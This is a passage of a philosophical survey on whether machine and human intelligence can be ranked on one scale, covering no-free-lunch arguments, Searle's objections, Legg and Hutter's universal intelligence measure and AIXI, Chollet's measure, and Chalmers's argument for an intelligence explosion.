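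A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also adapts to coins with other biases. A person can also notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads for each toss. Yudkowsky argued that these predictors can be informally ordered from less general to more general. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson more bluntly called the theorem trivial and its use to set limits on AI unpromising.

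The no free lunch theorem doesn't support Chollet's conclusion. Taken at face value, it implies that all searchers, including one that picks at random, perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Comparisons between them are therefore still meaningful, though they always end in a tie. Nobody who calls a person more intelligent than an octopus has that average in mind, since it gives a patternless world as much weight as ours.

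But Chollet was right that a claim about general problem-solving has to refer to some range of problems. Excluding patternless worlds still leaves a huge variety of problems, from proving theorems to calming a frightened horse. Yudkowsky's predictors are easy to rank because each can handle roughly what the previous one could, and more. When two systems are good at different real-world tasks, their ranking depends as much as before on how those tasks are weighted.

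### Intelligence in groups

Chollet also wrote that civilisation, not any one person, would create superhuman AI. Other critics go further and treat intelligence itself as collective. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) points out that researchers in the tradition that produced champion chess and Go programs regard intelligence as a feature of competing individuals, although the distinctively human parts of intelligence emerge through constant contact with other people.

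Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the idea of a single gigantic mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because human intelligence is already a property of groups. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy. In their view, the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

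They describe several earlier intelligence explosions, none of which began with a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations without rediscovering all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over periods longer than any one person's life. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks for a user, and they compare its growth to that of a city.

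Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. In an earlier study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and their co-authors found that the steps often read like a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. Training that rewards only correct answers makes this pattern more common. They also deliberately prompted and amplified the pattern, and report that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

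These results support the view that argument is useful, but they also weaken the case against a single powerful machine, because the debate took place inside one model. If a machine can produce both sides of an argument, it can get at least some of the benefits of arguing with others on its own. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that could copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and combine the results. It is not obvious how such an agent would differ from the single mind they reject. Yudkowsky had already told Chollet that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, provided it behaves coherently from the outside.

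Yudkowsky also doubted that people combine very well. In his MIRI reply he recalled a chess game that the world champion Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to show that the slowness of human speech wastes much of a group's brainpower. But this was only one game, and chess suits a lone expert unusually well. Thousands of ordinary engineers can build an airliner, which Kasparov could not have done by himself.

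The collective view moves the Singularity from a single machine to networks of people and machines more than it refutes it. Evans and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion is "already here" in such networks. These networks could still grow rapidly and do things that none of their members understand, as the scribe's accounts did. Good's loop could also continue, with each network designing a more capable successor.

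The claim that machines overtake people runs into trouble if both belong to one network, because they are no longer separate competitors. One could test whether the network works as well without its people. If it did, machines would have overtaken us at that work in the old sense. But if the network failed without its people and also failed without its machines, there might be no fact about how much of its success came from each, just as there is no fact about how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. This indeterminacy is limited, because we could still compare a mixed network with a group made up only of people.

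The older forms of collective growth would probably be too slow to count as a Singularity. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would in time raise intelligence without limit anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. He saw little reason to think that culture could, within a few centuries, make people as far superior to us as we are to mice. Evans and colleagues would need machines to speed up this growth a great deal, and the history of writing and law can't show that they will.

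### Intelligence in the eye of the observer

The philosopher John Searle denied that computers have any intelligence of their own, whether they work alone or in groups. His 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, "What Your Computer Can't Know", relied on a distinction between things that exist whatever anybody thinks about them and things that depend on people's attitudes. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind, and money and marriage as examples of the second. If everybody stopped accepting a banknote, it would still be paper, but it would no longer be money.

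Searle put a computer's calculations in the same category as money, which is money only because people treat it that way. When a person adds two and two, the addition is a real mental event, whether or not anyone else knows about it. The electrical changes in a pocket calculator are also real, but they count as addition only because conscious beings can interpret them that way. He had long argued that manipulating symbols according to rules does not amount to understanding. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses written instructions to answer messages in Chinese. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, though the man does not understand the messages.

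If a computer's intelligence is also a matter of interpretation, comparing it with human intelligence makes little sense, like asking whether a living actor is taller than a character in a novel. This would be a more radical objection than Chollet's, and it would apply however fast the machines improved. But Searle concluded that superintelligent computers "have, literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". If they have no intelligence, they have less than we do, and the claim that they will overtake us is false rather than meaningless.

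Searle also did not rule out other kinds of intelligent machines. He pointed out that an artificial heart need not contain muscle but must actually pump blood, which a computer model of a heart does not do. Similarly, an artificial brain would have to produce consciousness, not just simulate it, and he allowed that engineers might build one from quite different materials. If they did, and then built better ones, there could be an intelligence explosion even by his standards.

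The comparison with hearts also raises the question of which powers a machine has to copy. Ned O'Gorman remarked in his Hedgehog Review article that an artificial heart doesn't skip a beat in terror, yet Searle considered it a real artificial heart because it pumps. If what matters about intelligence is solving problems, then a computer can be intelligent, since a simulated chess player does play chess even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Searle's argument works only if intelligence requires consciousness, which is the point in dispute. One commenter in the forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work* objected that Searle had supported his view by contrasting human thought with a spell-checker, which can't show that no computer will ever have mental states.

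The step from interpretation to intelligence has another difficulty. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that many facts are neither independent of us nor dependent on our attitudes. Whether something is food depends on the substance and the animal that eats it, but sand is not food even if someone believes it is. Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds, either directly or through things such as books and computers. Even if he was right about information, an autopilot's ability to land an aeroplane is more like food than like money. It depends on aeroplanes and runways, but the autopilot can land the aeroplane even if nobody interprets its circuits.

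Floridi described present-day devices as no cleverer than a toaster, but insisted that they outperform us at more and more tasks. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) gives a similar but more impatient reply, that once a machine can argue with us about whether it is intelligent, it hardly matters what we call it.

Chalmers had already taken this approach in his 2010 paper, in answer to Searle's earlier work and a related argument by the philosopher Ned Block. He stipulated that, for his argument, intelligence is measured entirely by the physical outputs a system produces or would produce. He wrote that machines whose outputs appeared superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent.

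Searle answered this kind of reply in his review. He agreed that behaviour is enough if we only want a computer to fly aeroplanes or win at chess. But he argued that fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if its malice is real, which requires consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that the danger lies in what the machines do. A computer that runs the world economy could do enormous harm without any malice. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine that designs a better machine has done so whether or not it understands the design.

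Chalmers's stipulation therefore saves the prediction, but it has drawbacks. It sets aside whether the machines would understand anything, although he argues later in the paper that a system with the same internal computational structure as a human brain would also have a mind. The stipulation also covers machines that many people would not call intelligent. Block had imagined one that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. By the behavioural standard, that machine is as intelligent as the person whose conversation it reproduces.

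The stipulation also does not provide a scale, because anyone who measures intelligence by behaviour still has to choose how much each kind of behaviour counts.

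## The defence that defines intelligence as a single number

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a mathematical rule for weighing different kinds of behaviour that would give any agent a single score, including a person, a fly or a chess program. They did not want another IQ scale, because IQ compares a person with other people, and the population of machines changes with every new release.

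Legg and Hutter started by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition most critics could accept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that intelligence is one quantity, define it in almost the same way. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything determines how much each environment should count when intelligence is measured.

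### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter call their measure universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. The agent, π, is a rule for picking the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. An environment takes each action and sends back an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

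V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. An environment is computable if a program could reproduce its behaviour, including the probabilities of any chance events.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, one that prints a zero and repeats, but most random-looking strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

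### Why simple environments count more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. To choose the weights, Legg and Hutter considered the position of an agent that does not know which environment it is in and has many hypotheses that fit what it has seen. The usual advice, known as Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest hypothesis. People who set IQ tests rely on this too. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives these numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which no examiner would accept.

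Legg and Hutter also separated intelligence from luck. Suppose a stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will say yes every time. But the stranger plans to shoot anybody who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but that would not make the player intelligent. A good measure should therefore reward sound reasoning on average, even though such reasoning sometimes ends badly. Giving simple environments more weight has this effect, because agents that expect simple patterns then do best overall.

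This is a serious answer to critics who ask why one weighting should be better than another, since it doesn't depend on the habits of any species or culture. But Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle a question, which doesn't mean an examiner should use it to decide how much each task counts. Describing a hospital would take a very long program, so the task of running a hospital would get almost no weight. Yet most people would care more about a machine that could do that than about one that guesses coin tosses well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but likewise rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

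The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, scores very low because it is useless outside chess. A program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. A program that also remembers the previous step can do well in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", which the simpler program cannot. Legg and Hutter then add planning, which they illustrate with a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

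These comparisons are easy because each learning program can do what the previous one did and more. Legg and Hutter admitted that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They did not know how people would score, and wondered whether some existing learning algorithms might already do better, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Hardly anyone would have called it the Singularity if a modest program had outscored people on this measure in 2007.

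### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work, has the highest possible universal intelligence because it maximises what the formula measures. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it adjusts these probabilities to fit the evidence. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

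No general method finds the shortest program for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means a calculation can approach the true value in the long run but may never reach it.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite series of tests can rule out every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a fair reply to critics who call intelligence incoherent, because a quantity can be well defined and still impossible to calculate.

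In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) complained that Chalmers had cleverly avoided a proper definition of intelligence, and offered this definition, which he called objective, unbiased and universal. It gives every agent a number between zero and one, with AIXI at the upper limit.

### The same agents on another machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. One language may have a single command for shuffling a pack of cards, while another may require a page of instructions. K(μ) therefore has no definite value until somebody chooses a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

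Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game, whose programs are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be much longer). The maze then has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and the card game 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. Agent A is good at cards and agent B at mazes. A scores 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game, so its weighted total is 0.2/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.053. On a second machine, with commands better suited to cards, the maze program is 5 bits long and the card program is 3.

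| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward at cards | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.119 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.031 |

B is more intelligent on the first machine and A on the second, though neither agent has changed.

The usual reply is that reference machines differ only by a constant. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so if this program is *c* bits long, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to any other program. For some purposes, this difference is small enough to ignore. A few hundred extra bits hardly affect the measured complexity of an encyclopedia. If a predictor based on program length is given an endless sequence generated by a rule, changing the machine changes its total number of mistakes only by a constant, which matters less as the sequence continues.

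Rankings of agents have no such protection, because adding bits to a program divides its weight. In the example, each program's length changed by two bits, so each weight changed by a factor of four. If program lengths can change by up to *c* bits in either direction, one agent's score can rise by a factor of 2ᶜ while another's falls by the same factor. A ranking of two agents is therefore certain to stay the same only if one score is more than 2²ᶜ times the other. For two bits, that factor is 16, and B led by a factor of only about 1.5. For 100 bits, the factor has 61 digits.

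Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives another reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it receives about half of the total weight. An AIXI that uses these weights will do nothing for as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing nothing. Even if acting would be harmless, it never finds out, because what it observes while doing nothing fits both possibilities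 equally well.

Leike and Hutter call this choice of weights a dogmatic prior. In their example, an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The measure of intelligence has the same weakness. An examiner could find out what AIXI's first action will be, then put 99 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and full reward after any other. AIXI would score at most 0.01, and any agent that began differently would score at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. For agents with a limited lifetime, they constructed a machine on which every policy gets the same score,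 a result similar to the no-free-lunch theorem for search. Hutter had called the measure objective three years earlier, but he and Leike concluded that these intelligence scores are "entirely subjective".

They also proved that no policy dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents act differently in some situation, one can define an environment that leads to that situation, then rewards the seemingly weaker agent's choice forever and punishes the other's. Even AIXI does not dominate an agent that does nothing. Considering every possible environment therefore won't make all weightings agree, and to say that one system is better at everything, one has to exclude some environments.

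### The search for a natural machine

Defenders can reply that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree. Nobody would choose a computer with a short built-in program for punishing disobedience. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without simply choosing a favourite.

One suggestion is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. A bad machine may also be quite close to a good one. If AIXI follows the dogma unless its expected reward falls below 0.01, Leike and Hutter estimate that seven extra bits are enough to run the good machine's programs on the bad one. The translation in the other direction is longer, and its length depends partly on the complexity of the favoured policy, which is very low for a policy like "do nothing".

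Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt by Markus Müller (not the philosopher Vincent Müller) to avoid choosing a machine. He assigned probabilities to one machine imitating another, based on the lengths of the translation programs. No stable distribution over machines exists for these probabilities, so defenders cannot use one to decide which machines count as natural.

Hibbard (2008), who later answered Searle's review of Bostrom, showed that the measure can be unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained in some way. He also adapted the measure to simpler, finite machines and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version.

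Another repair, which Leike and Hutter credit to Legg and Veness, uses symmetric weights, so that an environment counts as much as a copy with its rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random or always does nothing then scores exactly one half, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the copy. Symmetry therefore prevents some of the silliest results, but it doesn't settle how agents that learn rank. If A and B do as well in the reversed maze and card game as in the originals, B still scores higher on the first machine and A on the second.

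Using carefully chosen questions, as psychologists do, is more stable. In the C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, people or programs complete sequences such as *a, d, g, j*, where the answer is *m*. A harder example is *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, which interleaves two simple patterns and continues with *g*. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. The test's measure of complexity includes running time, so a computer can calculate each question's difficulty. But Legg and Hutter objected that the test covers only passive prediction, whereas an agent in the real world also has to act.

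Researchers have tried to repair AIXI by making it explore more. An agent that explores enough can approach the best available reward on average, whichever reference machine its makers choose. Leike and Hutter warn that such an agent would have to try actions it knew were probably very harmful or dangerous. It could even meet this standard by falling into a trap where every policy did equally badly. More exploration also would not solve the scoring problem, since an examiner would still need weights to compare this agent with others.

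Leike and Hutter's proofs don't show that ordinary programming languages would rank ordinary agents differently. Deep Blue would probably score below a person on any reference machine a sensible examiner might choose. How people would compare with general-purpose AI systems is less clear, because each does better at some important tasks.

### Optimisation power and resources

Yudkowsky took a different approach in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finding what fraction are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. If the fraction is small, the agent has hit a target that chance would rarely hit. Its optimisation power, in bits, is:

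log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

For example, suppose someone wants to put eight different books in alphabetical order. There are 40,320 possible orders and only one is correct, so a perfect result represents about 15.3 bits of optimisation power. If 40 of the orders are at least as good as the one achieved, the result represents about 10 bits.

This calculation requires knowing what the agent wants and what would probably have happened without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such formulas, makes the second requirement explicit by assuming a default distribution of outcomes. The 15.3-bit figure assumes that every order is equally likely. If a librarian would have sorted the books half the time anyway, alphabetical order has a probability of about one half, and achieving it counts as only about one bit.

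A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he regarded intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, or optimisation power divided by the resources used, rather than the raw number of bits in an arbitrary domain. A participant in the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power* noted that without the division, exhaustive search would get the highest possible score.

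The definition then needs a common unit for resources. Suppose two machines find equally good designs for a bridge, each representing 20 bits. One takes an hour and uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the other takes four hours and uses 2 kilowatt-hours. The first machine does better per hour (20 bits against 5), but the second does better per kilowatt-hour (10 bits against 2). To say which is more intelligent, somebody must decide how much electricity an hour is worth. If money counts as a resource, it also needs an exchange rate with time and electricity.

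Even for a single method, the score also depends on how many designs it tries. Picking the best of a thousand random designs typically gives about 10 bits, and picking the best of a million gives about 20. The longer search scores twice as high but tries a thousand times as many designs, so its score per design is 500 times lower, even though both searches generate designs at random. A comparison of two systems would therefore have to fix the resources each may use, and it would still need weights to combine results from different domains.

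Legg and Hutter had already rejected this kind of division. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. In their view, engineers have good reason to care about efficiency, but it is not part of what intelligence means. Their example is persuasive if the question is what the rat can do, but someone who wants to know how well its brain is designed might reasonably give the rat the higher score.

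### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet denied in 2017 that there is any such thing as general intelligence, but later proposed his own measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge and abilities it starts with), its experience, and how difficult it is to get from these to the new skills. Chollet considers skill only the output of intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can make almost any system look clever at a particular task.

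This is consistent with his earlier essay because the measure always applies to a limited range of tasks. He recommends comparing general AI with people who start with similar knowledge. So unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, his isn't meant to place every possible mind on one scale.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes Chollet's measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure used to acquire them. Researchers can quantify these terms in different ways. Chollet used algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs, so his measure also depends on the choice of reference machine.

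Built-in knowledge is especially hard to measure. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 2,000. If the first program's makers gave it general knowledge about cards and the second started with none, the first is more efficient only if that knowledge is worth fewer than 1,950 practice games. Comparing a machine with a child would also require deciding how much knowledge the child inherited through evolution.

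Later versions of the measure have added more choices. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the skill gained by the sum of four inputs (data, energy, development and time), then multiplies by a factor for how well the system keeps itself going. Adding the inputs requires a common unit. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) instead divides the useful structure a system gains by the physical work it dissipates while learning. Work has a natural unit, which avoids adding unlike quantities, but somebody still has to decide which structure is useful.

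That paper also distinguishes learning from what a system can already do. A finished AI system that is no longer learning has zero learning efficiency but still has some intelligence. This matters for the Singularity because a machine that had learned slowly and wastefully could still design better machines than people can. For Good's purposes, how efficiently it had learned would be irrelevant unless that affected how quickly the next machine could learn.

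Chollet put his idea into practice with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which he designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising answers or trying every possibility. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker likes Chollet's definition very much, while the other doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The doubter accepts the more modest and more plausible claim that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence.

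### Definite scores and what they leave open

These definitions answer the objection that "more intelligent" cannot have a consistent meaning. Given a fixed reference machine, every agent has a definite universal intelligence score, even if nobody can calculate it. The claim that machines have overtaken people is then either true or false. The same applies to the other measures if someone specifies the tasks, resources and starting knowledge.

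Single-number definitions of intelligence do not answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no weighting is privileged. Defenders of universal intelligence still have to choose a reference machine and explain why anyone should prefer their definition to Yudkowsky's or Chollet's. Legg and Hutter's clever rat would score the same as a person on their measure, but far higher on a measure that divides by brain size. Its score on Chollet's measure would depend on how much practice it had needed.

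A defender might also look for the features that make temperature an important measure. Mercury and gas thermometers work differently but largely agree, and their readings predict which way heat will flow between two objects. A measure of intelligence would be important in a similar way if other reasonable measures usually ranked systems the same way, or if it predicted something its makers had not built into it, such as how well a system would design its successor.

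Legg and Hutter argued that their measure is meaningful whether or not one calls it intelligence, because an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. With a sensible reference machine, this is a good argument that agents near the top of the scale would be extremely capable. It helps much less in deciding whether a machine has just overtaken people, since a small difference in scores could disappear or reverse on another reference machine.

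## The defence that needs no single number

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine uses no weights and no reference machine. A machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity is ahead of people whether arithmetic counts for more than planning or less. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote before criticising, similarly requires a machine to do far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest". Some defenders of the Singularity therefore accept that intelligence may be a bundle of abilities with no overall score, but argue that machines could still overtake people.

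### Better at everything

Suppose that a third system, C, takes the tests of memory, arithmetic and planning on which A and B changed places.

| System | Memory | Arithmetic | Planning | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 30 | 71.7 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 80 | 63.3 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 97 | 85 | 92.3 | 89.4 |

C comes first in both of the last two columns, and it would come first under any other weights an examiner chose. It beats A by 5, 2 and 55 points on the three tests, and its overall lead is a weighted average of those leads, so it is always positive. Even an examiner who counts only arithmetic puts C ahead of A by 2 points. C beats B by 35, 47 and 5 points, so its overall lead over B is never less than 5. An examiner who judges each system by its worst result also prefers C, whose lowest score is 85, compared with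 50 and 30 for the other two. C dominates both of them, meaning that it scores higher on every test, so no sensible way of combining the scores can put either ahead of it.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used this idea against Kelly soon after his essay came out. The post points out that all five of Kelly's claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine only has to outperform us, not think as we do or improve without limit. To answer the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, the post compares intelligence with playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting. Its author admits to being far worse than every major-league centre fielder at each of these skills, so we can tell who is the better player without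 weighing one skill against another.

One reader objected in the comments that we know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. The reader has a point, because dominance always depends on a list of tasks. Baseball supplies that list, and if it had included computer science, the blogger might have beaten a few of the professionals. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across every computable environment, so the list has to leave some environments out. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes those that exist only to punish one particular agent, though somebody still has to decide which domains are of interest. This is easier than choosing weights, because two examiners who disagree about whether poetry matters more than chess can put both on the list, and a machine that is better at both will satisfy them.

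How finely the examiners divide the tasks matters more. C's 85 for planning might be an average of 95 for journeys, 95 for budgets and 65 for building projects. If B scores 80 on each, C no longer dominates B, and an examiner who cares mainly about building projects will put B first. A longer, more detailed list is more likely to include something that people still do better.

Bostrom's "virtually" allows for a few such exceptions, but the comparison then depends again on how the tests are weighted. Suppose a machine leads a person by 20 points on 999 tests and trails by 20 on the thousandth. The person comes out ahead only if that one test has more than half the total weight, and such a weighting would be hard to justify. If the machine trails by 80 points on that test, more than a fifth of the weight is enough. Near-dominance is therefore a good reason to call the machine more intelligent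 when the exceptions are few and mild, and a weaker one when they include something like recognising a fire.

Dominance also changes what overtaking would look like. On a single scale, a machine must equal humans before it surpasses them, but with many separate scores it need not match them on all at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Schneider's warning that people who expect a machine to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. Present systems would have to get worse at some things to match an ordinary person. Princeton CITP likewise expects machines to surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions.

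Dominance begins when machines pass people at the last task. If machines passed people at arithmetic in 1950, at memory in 2000 and at planning in 2040, dominance on those three tests would begin in 2040. By then, machines might already have transformed most of the world. So dominance makes "machines overtake people" a definite event, though perhaps a late and undramatic one.

### The forecast that people will keep a lead

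Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to stay ahead of machines at some tasks, partly because data and training have limits. Their examples of tasks that are hard for machines include reliably interpreting everyday scenes and doing skilled work with the hands. A defender might leave manual skill off the list of intellectual activities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel insist that grasping an object with five fingers takes intelligence too.

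This forecast is about engineering and leaves the definition intact, but some defenders dispute it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post, replies to Kelly and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had compared mental abilities to sliders that mostly work against one another, so that raising attention might lower memory. The post argues that many limits on human thought come from biology. A bigger brain uses more energy and has to fit through the birth canal, and much smaller neurons would misfire at random. Natural selection also favoured reproduction and getting on with a group, not large-scale engineering. A machine could give up many abilities that an animal needs and use the freed resources for others. It might even switch between styles of thinking to suit the task, so a trade-off between memory and creativity would be temporary.

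This is more convincing about brains than about machines. Evolution left us with odd constraints, but that doesn't show that engineers will escape their own. The post accepts that silicon has limits too, but expects them to lie far above ours. Its argument is stronger when it stops comparing intelligence altogether. Kelly can deny that a person is smarter than a squirrel, but people still decide whether to cut down the squirrel's tree. The post therefore counts only the skills needed to predict and influence the world. A machine could far outperform us at these and still be hopeless at jokes and needlework. But the post admits that nobody knows very well which skills these are.

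### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Dominance describes where machines might end up, but not how they would get there. Chalmers offers an argument for that, with three premises.

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, his name for superintelligence.

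He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, resource shortages, or decisions by people or machines not to continue.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on what he calls extendible methods, which their users can easily improve. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. More accurate brain emulation would not lead beyond the human level either. Learning algorithms are extendible, because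 programmers can usually improve one that works.

The third premise is Good's loop, which Chalmers sets out as a mathematical induction. If each machine can build another that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. The induction depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* counts this thesis among the argument's undersupported growth assumptions.

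All three premises compare systems by intelligence, and Chalmers had admitted that the terms AI+ and AI++ make no sense without such comparisons. He therefore gives a second version of the argument, under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", which replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, G and H. G is something like programming ability, which helps a system that has it build systems with more of it. H is a capacity that people care about for other reasons, such as skill at some kind of scientific reasoning.

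1. People can build a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. When one system has more G than another, the best system it can build has more G too, by at least the same proportion.
3. So, absent defeaters, each generation has more G than the last, and the growth continues for as long as step 2 holds.
4. A large enough amount of G brings any given level of H.
5. So H also rises far above the human level.

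Suppose that human programming ability is 100 on some scale and that the best system we can build scores 110. This system has 1.1 times our ability, so by step 2 it can build a system that scores at least 1.1 times as high as itself, or 121. After *n* generations, the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, so 49 generations are enough to multiply the original ability by a hundred. If scientific reasoning reaches the desired level only when programming ability has grown a thousandfold, 73 generations are enough.

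The fourth step requires less than it seems to, because H can grow much more slowly than G. If reasoning ability gained only one point each time programming ability doubled, it would still eventually pass any given level. Chalmers relaxes the other conditions too. The loop only has to run long enough to reach the level in question, and it only has to work for one kind of machine that people can build and that can build others of its kind.

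This argument does not require deciding whether a programmer is more intelligent than a poet, and in that respect it answers the incoherence objection. But step 2 compares proportions, so G has to be a quantity with a meaningful ratio scale. Chalmers has replaced a single measure of intelligence with a single measure of a narrower ability, which critics can challenge in the same way. Programming consists of many skills, and a new system might write faster code than its predecessor but be worse at finding mistakes. Whether it has more G then depends on how we weight those skills.

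### Would anything else improve with it?

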